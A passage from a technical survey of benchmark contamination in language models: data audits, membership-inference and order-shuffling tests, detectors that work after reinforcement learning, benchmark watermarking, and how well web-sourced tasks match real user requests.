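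The text comes from the Pile, a 2020 training set; DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages up to 2022; and three crawls of the web from early 2025 by the organisation Common Crawl. Xu and colleagues took test items from 24 benchmarks, cut each into overlapping snippets of 50 characters, and calculated

η = (snippets that occur in the corpus) ÷ (all snippets of the item).

They call an item dirty if η is at least 80%, suspicious from 20% to 80%, and clean below 20%. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for some of the benchmarks.

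| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl of January 2025 | Next crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
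| HLE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SQuAD has the highest rate, but that rate is the weakest evidence of contamination. For reading benchmarks, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so many of these matches may be the harmless kind that OpenAI found in 2020. The rates for MMLU and ARC-Challenge are more worrying because they come from matches to the questions themselves.

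The differences between the two crawls show that the results depend heavily on which pages a crawler visits. They also make it hard to infer a trend from small numbers, such as the 10% for AIME 2024, which is three problems out of 30. HLE was new in January 2025, so its zeros are not surprising. A few months later, Perplexity's agents were already finding apparent copies of its questions.

A language model then sorted the dirty items by what the matching pages contained. In the January 2025 crawl, 58% appeared with their answers in the benchmark's own format, and another 6% with the answer in ordinary prose. For 30%, the page had the question but no answer. Another 3% were false matches, usually of very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appeared in an unrelated piece of dialogue. In DCLM-baseline, 83% appeared with the answer in the original format.

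Xu and colleagues identify four causes:

- The benchmark's makers took the item from the web. This applies to AIME problems and to the software bugs in SWE-bench.
- Other benchmarks or quiz sites copied the item from the benchmark, as happened with GSM8K.
- A paper or blog post quoted the item as an example, as with GPQA.
- The item coincides with text from another online source. Their example comes from MMLU.

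MMLU's makers collected many of its questions from free practice exams online, so the last example may belong under the first cause. The cause matters for prevention because a canary string or a restricted download can't remove a page that is older than the benchmark. The researchers illustrate the causes with seven cases and don't count how common each cause is.

The search is case-sensitive and finds only exact matches. The planet question is 54 characters long and yields a single snippet, so the search would miss a page that printed "Solar System" with capitals, and the question would look clean. The rates therefore exclude many altered copies, but they overstate contamination for reading passages.

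### Audits of post-training data in 2026

*K2-Horizon* searched both pretraining data and the data for later stages. It removed 88,625 documents, which had 197,149 matches with test items, and still had more to remove from two datasets. The highest match rate was only 0.026% of documents, in a fine-tuning dataset of worked reasoning.

As with Soofi S, the relevant measure is the share of test items that were matched, not the small share of training documents. MMLU alone accounted for 117,227 matches. It has about 14,000 test questions, so the matches could cover every question about eight times or a few popular ones thousands of times. The developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Anyone who tests the models on the other benchmarks should first ask what the scan found for them.

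*daVinci-Prover* reports that its training data contained 29 of 2,137 test problems (1.4%) before the matches were removed. For the benchmark miniF2F, the share was 6.6%. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, an audit after training found that 27.1% of the items in a Russian benchmark of attacks on AI systems overlapped with the training data, because the developers had used the repository behind the benchmark as a source. They had also disguised some of the repository's examples to create harder training cases, and their search can't detect those.

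In multilingual data, false positives can outnumber real matches. *Jais 3* (2026), on a model built mainly for Arabic, reports 111,089 matching lines in the data for one stage of training. On review, 86% of these matched only text such as verses of the Quran, religious sayings and standard instructions, which appear in thousands of documents as well as in the benchmarks. The developers kept those lines and removed the other 15,689. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead reports removing 60,367 examples, or 17% of one multilingual dataset, and acknowledges that most were false positives. This is safer for the benchmark scores but discards a lot of good training data.

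Some audits find almost nothing because they look for the wrong kind of copy. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) had models rephrase web pages and then searched the results for shared runs of ten words. The search flagged at most 0.057% of the documents, which the paper calls negligible. But rephrasing breaks up those runs, so the search would probably miss a page with a reworded test question. *Tmax* (2026) found overlaps of at most 0.5% between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and several training sets for command-line agents. It compared only the task descriptions, so it would miss a training example that solves the same task under a different description.

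*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) searched about six million examples and found no exact duplicates of test questions. It describes an earlier filtering step as reducing the risk of leakage, but not as proof that nothing leaked. Auditors could learn more from a search that finds no duplicates if they first planted some exact, reworded and translated test questions in the data and counted how many the search recovered.

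### Learning from the copy, and data that outsiders cannot search

Even a perfect search would show only that a question was in the training data. The controlled experiments showed that whether the model learned it depends on how often it appeared, how late in training it appeared, and how large the model is. In a talk abstract included in *The First Data Contamination Workshop* (Sainz, García Ferrero and colleagues, 2024), Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta similarly says that contamination and its effects are hard to assess even for people who have the training data.

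Most people don't have a model's training data to search. Public crawls are a rough substitute, since developers draw on them, but each company filters them differently and adds text of its own. The January 2025 crawl contained 13.5% of MMLU questions, but that figure is not the contamination rate of any particular model.

For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what developers say about their filters. Spiesberger and colleagues compared nine model releases and found that every method the developers described looks for shared wording, using n-grams with n between 10 and 20 where they gave a value. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a search by meaning, and it doesn't explain the method. For newer releases, developers often leave the subject out or refer to older reports.

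The remaining option is to prompt the model and check its outputs for recognisable test items. Finding none is also weak evidence against contamination, because the training data may still have included those items, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) warns.

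## Detecting leaks from a model's answers alone

When developers keep their training data private, outsiders who suspect a leak can test only the model. Some tests need only the text of its answers, while others need the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open model, but many commercial services do not return them. Every test compares the model's behaviour on suspected items with its behaviour on something else, and the result means little if the two sets of material differ in ways other than whether the model saw them in training.

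### Shuffling the questions

One way to avoid such differences is to compare a benchmark with itself. A dataset host stores the questions in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned that order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark file. If the benchmark's makers put the questions in random order, a model that never trained on the file should not systematically favour the published order over any other. The auditor calculates the log probability of the whole file (the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities), shuffles the questions m times and repeats the calculation for each version. The p-value is

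p = (k + 1) ÷ (m + 1),

where k is the number of shuffled versions with a higher log probability than the published one.

Suppose an auditor runs this test on the 1,000-question benchmark that contains the pump question. The published order has a log probability of −81,240, and two of 99 shuffled versions score higher. The published order therefore ranks third of the 100 versions, so p is 0.03. If the model had never trained on the file, a result at least this extreme would occur 3% of the time. Every version contains the same questions, so their difficulty, topic and style cannot explain the result.

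With 99 shuffles, p can never fall below 0.01, and much smaller values would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into r shards of neighbouring questions. For each shard i they calculate

sᵢ = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders,

and use a t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero. With 50 shards, an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, t is 2 ÷ (5/√50), or about 2.8, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.003.

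To see how many copies the test needs, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The sharded test detected every set with at least ten copies, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three sets that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the easy part of ARC. Even if no model had seen the benchmarks, a set of about 30 tests would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one value that low, so this is only weak evidence of a leak, as they acknowledge.

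The test may wrongly flag a file whose questions are not in random order. If the file lists related questions together, a model may give the published order a higher probability without having seen it. This probably happened with MMLU, where the test flagged 14 of the 57 subject files even for models that could not have trained on them, so Oren and colleagues left those files out.

The test also misses many real leaks, because it works only if the model trained on the questions in their published order. That order is lost if the user who merged a dozen mathematics datasets also shuffled them, and the college's exam paper never followed that order.

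### Loss and Min-K%

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the text, the average negative log probability of its N tokens:

loss(x) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens).

A low loss means that the model predicts the text well. It may have trained on the text, but models also predict simple, conventional text well without having seen it.

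Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed the Min-K% score in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It is the average log probability of the k% of tokens with the lowest probability, and they set k to 20. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability, and training on the text makes those words more probable. Wei and colleagues used a later refinement, Min-K%++, when they corrected scores by spiking.

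Take a text of ten tokens. Eight have a probability of 0.5 whether or not the model trained on the text, and the other two are numbers that are hard to guess:

| | Probabilities of the two numbers | Loss | Min-K%, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that has not seen the text | 0.01 and 0.02 | 1.41 | −4.26 |
| Model that has seen the text | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.81 | −1.26 |

The loss changes by 0.6 and Min-K% by 3.0, because the eight easy tokens no longer dilute the difference.

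Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. On WikiMIA, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia articles about events, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for the loss. The seen articles date from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 or later, so the models tested could not have trained on the unseen articles.

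### Detecting the date instead of the leak

That design has a serious flaw, because an article about 2023 differs from one about 2015 in ways unrelated to any model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) demonstrated this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Without using a language model's output, they trained a simple classifier on the words in some of the articles and tested it on the rest. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the seen articles, while the best published membership test identified 43.2%. Checking only the dates mentioned in each article identified 52.3%.

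They beat the best published results on seven other datasets in the same way. Narrowing the gap in time did not remove the problem. In one dataset, the seen papers were from February 2023 and the unseen ones from March, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

These results show that a good score on such datasets is no evidence that a membership test detects anything other than dates, though they don't prove that such tests detect only dates. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can estimate a test's false-alarm rate without a proper sample of unseen data, and reports that current tests are largely ineffective once the differences are removed.

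*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for this. A model typically trains on a huge amount of text and only once on each passage, which leaves little trace. Unseen texts also share many phrases with seen ones, which makes the two hard to tell apart. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% also tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words. It could therefore wrongly flag a benchmark of simple school questions as leaked.

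Rewording makes detection harder still. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.56–0.62 on five older open models, depending on text length, and 0.53–0.58 on paraphrases.

As a remedy, Das and colleagues recommend testing detectors on models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, also recommends randomised splits, as well as inserting unique random sequences into training data. Researchers have only partly followed this advice. *Gap-K%* (2026), which introduces another detector, still uses WikiMIA, along with a second dataset built for models trained on the Pile.

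With a properly matched sample, even a weak detector would be useful for judging whether a benchmark as a whole has leaked. Suppose the makers write 2,000 questions, publish a random 1,000 and keep the rest secret. A detector with an AUC of only 0.55 is nearly useless for any single question. But if none of the questions had leaked, the AUC over all 2,000 would have a standard error of about 0.013, so 0.55 would be almost four standard errors above chance. The main obstacle for auditors is that few benchmarks have a secret half.

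### Asking for the missing part

Auditors who have only a model's text output can ask the model to complete a test item. Oren and colleagues describe two early versions. In one, the auditor asks the model to write out examples from a named test set. In the other, the auditor gives the model the beginning of an item, and a second model judges how closely the continuation matches the original. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 similarly on the MATH-500 problems, and OpenAI used a more persistent form of this method to probe coding models.

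The part of a question hidden from the model should be something it could not work out. If a question begins "A pump empties a 900-litre tank in 45 minutes. At the same rate, how long does it take to", the ending is fairly predictable except for the number in it, 1,500. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a method for multiple-choice questions called TS-Guessing. The auditor hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject helps a model find the right answer but not the exact wording of a wrong one. Commercial models often guessed the hidden option correctly.

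In a recognition test, the auditor shows the model the original question among three paraphrases and asks which one is from the benchmark. Guessing gives 25%, so 40 correct choices out of 100 would be well above chance. But machine-written paraphrases may sound less natural than the original, so the auditor should also run the test on new questions that no model has seen.

Exact matches are weaker evidence of a leak when the answers are short. Li and Flanigan counted how often models reproduced the exact reference query in Spider, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Across models, the count correlated with accuracy (R = 0.88), which they treat as strong evidence that contamination raised the scores. But a question such as "How many singers are there?" has one obvious query, so a more accurate model would match more of the reference answers even if it had never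 seen them. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of contamination than they suggest.

A failed completion shows little. A model may have learned the answer to a question without being able to recite the question.

### New questions and altered questions

Evaluators can also compare a model's score on an old benchmark with its score on questions it cannot have trained on. LiveCodeBench, for example, continually collects programming problems from three contest websites. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that evaluators can use the release dates to select problems newer than a model's training data.

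If a leak affects a share c of the old items, the gap between the two scores is

old score − new score = c(b − a) + (A − B),

where A and B are the accuracies that the model would have on the old and new items without any leak. The first term is the inflation from the leak. The second is the difference in difficulty, and the auditor sees only the sum. A 10-point drop could mean 10 points of inflation, or none if the new questions are harder or cover topics the model knows less well. Contest problems may also get harder from year to year.

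Comparing several models helps somewhat. If most models score 4 points lower on the new questions and one scores 12 points lower, the new questions are probably harder by about 4 points, and a leak could explain the other 8. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that such comparisons must also allow for differences between model families and sensitivity to the prompt.

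New items written to match the old ones reduce the difficulty problem. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems designed to match GSM8K. Some models scored several points lower on it than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even perfectly matched items would miss inflation that carries over to unleaked items of the same kind. When Spiesberger and colleagues leaked half of MuSR, accuracy on the other half rose just as much, so new items of that kind would have shown no gap.

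Auditors can also alter the old questions. The pump question might become, "A pump empties an 800-litre tank in 40 minutes. At the same rate, how long does it take to empty a tank of 1,400 litres?" The method is the same, but the answer is 70 minutes instead of 75. A current model would solve both by reasoning, which hides any memory of the original. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) therefore cuts off the model's reasoning and makes it answer at once. If the model gets the original items right but fails on others with the same structure, memory is a likely explanation. This test is also meant to catch leaks of reworded items, which most older detectors miss.

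### LiveBrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents on fresh questions. Each of its 335 human-written questions depends on at least one obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from places such as software vulnerability databases, earthquake records and sports results. Three people tried each question, and the makers dropped any question that someone solved within 30 minutes.

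The table compares some of the 11 models with their results on BrowseComp, all with the same search tools.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

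The drop is 25 to 40 points in the paper's abstract, but 14 to 36 in its results, with an average of about 29.

Scores are lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp partly because models already know many of BrowseComp's answers. Without tools, one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts, while every model stayed below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. The paper stresses that this need not be contamination, since a model can know the relevant facts from ordinary articles without having trained on the question. Copies of the answers on the web probably explain only a little of the drop. When Pang and colleagues blocked those copies for five other agents, scores fell by at most 5.1 points.

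The makers also checked difficulty better than most. People who had not written any of the questions tried both benchmarks and solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. This is good evidence that the new questions are not much harder for people. They could still be harder for agents, for example if the agents' search service covers recent, obscure pages poorly, or if the models know less about software vulnerabilities than about BrowseComp's subjects.

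The paper concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on fresh questions. That conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek v3.2, which came last on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Among the other ten models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.9. BrowseComp greatly overstates how well agents find new facts, but it still ranks most of them in roughly the right order.

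### Few-shot ability on older and newer tasks

Release dates can also reveal task contamination, in which a model has trained on many examples of a task that is supposed to be new to it. Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. For each model, they separated the datasets released before its training data was collected from those released afterwards. They checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label.

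Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. On tasks that could not have been contaminated, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. Much of the apparent few-shot learning may therefore have been familiarity with the task.

To address the difficulty problem, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be hard for language models and showed that the accuracy of models fine-tuned for each remaining task was unrelated to the task's release year. But a task that is easy for a fine-tuned model can still be hard for a model given only three examples, and several of the newer datasets cover specialised subjects such as legal wills and central-bank statements. Release dates are also an imperfect guide to what a model was trained on. One dataset was released after the cutoff for the GPT-3 models' training data,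 but its creators had already tested those models on it, so OpenAI may have collected the examples as user input.

These results are for models released between 2020 and 2023. Since then, developers have begun deliberately training models on common task formats, as with Soofi S. The LiveBrowseComp scores show that current models can handle questions about facts newer than their training data, but they may have been trained on thousands of similar search tasks.

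### After reinforcement learning

Loss and Min-K% rely on pretraining and supervised fine-tuning making the training text more probable. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for reaching correct answers by whatever reasoning it produces, so it may not have the same effect.

Reinforcement learning can hide an earlier leak. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) leaked test questions during supervised fine-tuning and then continued training with reinforcement learning. Ten existing detectors generally became less accurate, while the inflated scores largely remained. Developers could exploit this to cheat, but it can also happen by accident, since reinforcement learning is a normal part of training.

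Newer detectors instead check whether the model keeps returning to the same line of reasoning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, ask the model to solve a problem and then to solve it in a different way. Their method, Self-Critique, measures the model's uncertainty at each token of both answers. If the uncertainty follows a very similar pattern in both, the model probably practised the problem in training.

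*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. The method samples many solutions to one problem and measures how much editing it takes to turn each solution into the one most similar to it. The score, Min-kNN Distance, is the average of the k smallest of these distances. A low score suggests that the model has settled into a few standard solutions.

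*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) blanks out key information in a problem and measures how much the model's internal values change at each layer, compared with similar problems. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

| Method | Access needed | AUC in its own paper | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | token probabilities | 0.70 and 0.64 | two models, averaged over four sets of problems |
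| Min-kNN Distance | answers only | 0.70 | average over eight models |
| LaRA | internal values | 0.80 | the best of three models, 60 problems |

These figures are uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues tested Self-Critique, its average AUC was 0.51, barely better than guessing. For four of their eight models, they repeated Tao and colleagues' set-up with the same two types of logic puzzle, and the average was 0.50, compared with 0.66 in the original paper. The two groups trained their models separately, so the method may depend on training details that an auditor would not know.

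The critics' objection to WikiMIA also applies here. For LaRA, the seen problems came from each model's training set and the unseen ones from a different source, AIME 2026. Zhang and colleagues also used different sources for four public models. Their other four models were trained for the experiment and provide a fairer test. Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.68 on them. A model may also give similar answers to a problem only because the problem is easy.

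Even taken at face value, the best of these results is too weak to judge individual questions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, LaRA found 46% of the problems a model had already seen, and that was for the model on which it worked best. If 100 of 1,000 benchmark questions had leaked, it would flag 46 of them along with 45 clean ones.

### Marking a benchmark before release

Most of these difficulties arise because auditors look for a comparison after the leak. Benchmark makers can create one in advance, most simply by shuffling the questions before publication and saying so, as Oren and colleagues recommend. Shuffling makes the order test valid.

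To watermark a benchmark, its creators use a language model to rewrite each question before release, slightly favouring words from a secret list that changes with the preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference. A model trained on the questions may pick up a slight preference for the same words, and an auditor who knows the list can test whether that model chooses them more often than expected by chance.

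In a simpler design, a benchmark's makers write two wordings of each question, toss a coin to decide which one to publish, and keep the other secret. An auditor then calculates a model's loss on both. If the model never trained on the benchmark, the published wording should have the lower loss about half the time. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is about 16, so the published wording would have the lower loss on 560 or more by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The coin toss ensures that neither group of wordings is systematically simpler or more natural, so the test avoids the flaw that Das and colleagues found. A canary string allows a similar comparison with other random strings, but people can delete it without changing the questions.

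The main drawback is that existing benchmarks are already public in their original wording. A thorough rewording or translation would also weaken the mark, and the college's exam paper would never have contained it. If the unpublished wordings leak, the comparison no longer works.

### Examples in a hidden prompt

A test answer can also reach a model through a prompt that outsiders can't read, as in two of ForgeCode's tasks on Terminal-Bench. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, tried to find out from a model's answers alone whether a particular example was in such a prompt. They used several methods:

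- They asked the model directly whether it had seen the sentence before.
- They gave it the first three words and checked how closely its continuation matched the rest.
- If the model could reply only with a label, they repeatedly told it a wrong label for the example and counted how many repetitions it took before the model gave that label too. It tended to hold out longer if the prompt contained the example with the right label.

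On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect detection 100, the last method scored over 95 against LLaMA on two datasets and over 60 against GPT-3.5 on another. These results are much better than most for detecting training data, probably because the prompt is directly available to the model when it answers.

These were older models with a fixed prompt of a few examples. A system that searches for new examples for every question is harder to test, because the auditor's query can change the prompt. If an auditor asks about the pump question, the system may search for it, find the merged file and add the question to its prompt. The test would then come out positive even if the question had never been in the prompt before.

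### What a positive or a negative result justifies

A positive result is strong evidence of a leak only if the auditor knows how often the test gives false alarms. That rate is known when the test relies on random order or a coin toss. A high Min-K% score without a matched comparison is only a reason to investigate further. None of the tests for training data shows how much a leak raised the benchmark score, since a model can memorise a question it would have answered correctly anyway.

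A drop in a model's score on fresh questions shows that the old score overstates how well the model will do on new questions like these, though the drop alone can't establish a leak. For someone choosing a search agent to find recent facts, the overstatement matters more than its cause.

A negative result is weaker evidence against a leak when the test misses more leaks. If an auditor initially puts the probability of a leak at 50% and uses a test that detects 40% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, a positive result raises that probability to 89%, but a negative one lowers it only to 39%. Many tests detect far fewer than 40% of leaks when the leaked questions were reworded or appeared only once, so a negative result then barely changes the probability.

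## How well examples found on the web represent real tasks

Examples that contain no test items can still poorly predict how a system will do on real work. A developer who searches the web for solved tasks finds only those that somebody wrote up and published. Exam questions spread easily because they are short, have official answers, and are simple for quiz sites and dataset builders to copy. Search agents also come across test answers through these copies. Coding exercises with automatic checks spread similarly.

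Most ordinary work doesn't appear on the web. When a café manager redoes the week's rota because two people are ill, the details are in private messages and a spreadsheet, and nobody publishes the correct answer, if there is one. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that in sectors with sensitive data, developers often can't get enough real material and train on oversimplified examples instead. Real requests can also be much longer than the 25-word pump question. In the conversations behind *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), users' first messages averaged about 366 tokens, though a few long pasted documents may account for much of that.

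Some types of task, such as planning a rota, may be missing from examples found on the web, and others may appear in the wrong proportions. Copies can also make the examples look more varied than they are. For instance, a question about a pump, its copy in a merged file and a version that adds a drain count as three examples but test the same skill. Merging copies solves this problem and reweighting can help with wrong proportions, but missing types of task require new examples.

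### Benchmarks compared with requests and jobs

An early study, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to label 94,145 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share, and compared them with 2,911 English text datasets on Hugging Face. Question answering and text classification made up more than two thirds of the datasets, but almost all the users wanted free-form text.

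Users also asked for things that researchers rarely tested, such as advice (3% of requests), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%). Together with discussion, analysis and evaluation, these made up about 23% of requests. One user wanted a driving route from London to Nice with at most five hours of driving a day and stops to charge an electric car. People who share their conversations may not be typical users, and the samples came from splitting 51,000 conversations, so long ones could count more than once. But the datasets came from the same site that AgenticDS and Prompt2Model search for training data.

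*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares agent benchmarks with the US labour market. The researchers collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and used a language model to match the tasks to O*NET, a US government database of occupations and work activities. In a check of 90 examples, people and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

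Most of the benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, which Wang and colleagues calculate provides 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the examples involved management, 0.7% architecture and engineering, and 0.3% legal work. Between 70% and 88% of the work in these three fields is digital, so physical labour can't explain the gaps. Wang and colleagues attribute them to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. They don't test this explanation, but it fits the pattern. The same preference shapes what people publish as worked examples.

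The size of a benchmark says little about its variety. The table converts the paper's coverage percentages into numbers of categories.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered, of 23 | Skills covered, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBench | 20,020 | 10 | 20 |
| WorkArena | 16,833 | 6 | 9 |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 2 | 5 |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 7 | 23 |

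Many tasks in the larger benchmarks are so similar that Wang and colleagues stopped sampling from a benchmark once new tasks added little coverage. This left 10,288 tasks, which covered about as much as the full set. Coverage is easy to achieve, since a single matching task is enough for a whole job family to count as covered.

A benchmark on a single subject can also miss what users want. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) reports that climate benchmarks emphasise science and looking up facts, while users more often want practical knowledge and structured explanations.

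### What people ask chatbots to do

Employment is only an indirect guide to what people want from AI, so researchers also study conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product (1.5 million, according to OpenAI). Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for a relatively small share. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% by July 2025.

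Computing and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of Claude usage but 4% of US jobs, according to the June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026). That 4% is about half the employment share they give, so agent benchmarks may be skewed even further toward this work than Wang and colleagues report. In Claude's chat and Cowork products, the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

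Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a project outside the companies, analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 US adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations, counting only those mainly about health and medicine. The share was 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health, including emotional support. A developer who wants to match real use therefore has to choose both a population and a set of categories, and either choice can at least double or halve a share.

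### One hundred retrieved tasks

In a hypothetical example, a company wants an assistant for its office staff. A developer retrieves 100 solved tasks from the web, and the assistant gets 84 of them right. The developer then merges duplicate tasks and compares the mix of task types with a sample of the staff's actual requests. For simplicity, we assume that the assistant's accuracy on each type of task is the same before and after merging.

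| Type of task | Retrieved | After merging copies | Share after merging | Share of staff requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 60 | 20 | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Coding exercises | 30 | 10 | 25% | 10% | 80% |
| Writing and editing | 10 | 10 | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| Planning | 0 | 0 | 0% | 30% | unknown |

Only 40 of the original 100 tasks are distinct. Merging the copies lowers the score to 32 out of 40, or 80%, because the exam and coding tasks had more copies.

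Reweighting replaces each type's share of the examples with its share of real requests. If type k has a share wₖ of requests and the system's accuracy on it is sₖ, the reweighted score is

Σ wₖsₖ ÷ Σ wₖ,

where both sums run over the types that have examples. Here these types cover 70% of requests, so the score is (0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.7, or 67%. The system is the same, but its score is 17 points lower than on the original 100 tasks.

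Reweighting also reduces how much some leaks inflate the score. If leaked answers had added 20 points to the accuracy on exam questions, they would have raised the original score by 12 points but the reweighted score by only 3. However, reweighting makes the score less certain. The ten writing tasks now carry 71% of the weight, and the standard error rises from about 6 points for the 40 distinct tasks to about 11.

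The formula can't estimate accuracy on planning, because there are no planning examples to weight. If the system's accuracy on planning is p, its accuracy on all staff requests is 47% + 0.3p, which could be anywhere from 47% to 77%. A developer who reports 67% is assuming that the system plans as well as it does everything else. To measure p, the developer has to collect some planning tasks, probably from the staff.

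Examples from the web can also differ from real requests of the same type. The ten writing tasks might be model cover letters, while the staff want help with a tense email thread. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, show that matching categories leaves many such differences in place. They trained classifiers to tell which of two conversation collections a user's messages came from, then selected equal-sized subsets with the same mix of purposes, topics, follow-up patterns and lengths. For the three pairs they tested, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

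Suh and Chang also trained models on different collections to simulate users, and the scores of the assistants that talked to these simulated users varied substantially with the collection. Differences within categories can therefore matter for an evaluation, although a classifier might also pick up differences in style that don't affect how hard a request is. Reweighting by category would not remove the effect of differences within categories from the score.

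### Repeated requests in usage data

Merging duplicates is usually right for examples from the web, where a question may appear 20 times because 20 sites reprinted it. In usage data, 20 identical requests may come from 20 people with the same need, and merging them would understate how common that need is.

Many of the prompts in a public dataset may also come from one person's program. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT models in return for their data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found many prompts in it with identical templates for jobs such as translation, as if somebody had connected the free chatbot to their own software. To remove shared networks, the study excluded 3,099 IP addresses that had very many conversations or were linked to several countries or languages, which together accounted for 677,000 conversations. *A paradox of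 AI fluency* (2026) describes two more groups of templated transcripts in WildChat, one related to the image generator Midjourney and the other from a chatbot in a Blockman Go group, and notes that both are real patterns of use.

Whether to merge such requests depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer planning computing capacity should count every request, but one estimating how many people need a task should count users, as far as the data allow.

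### What usage data leave out

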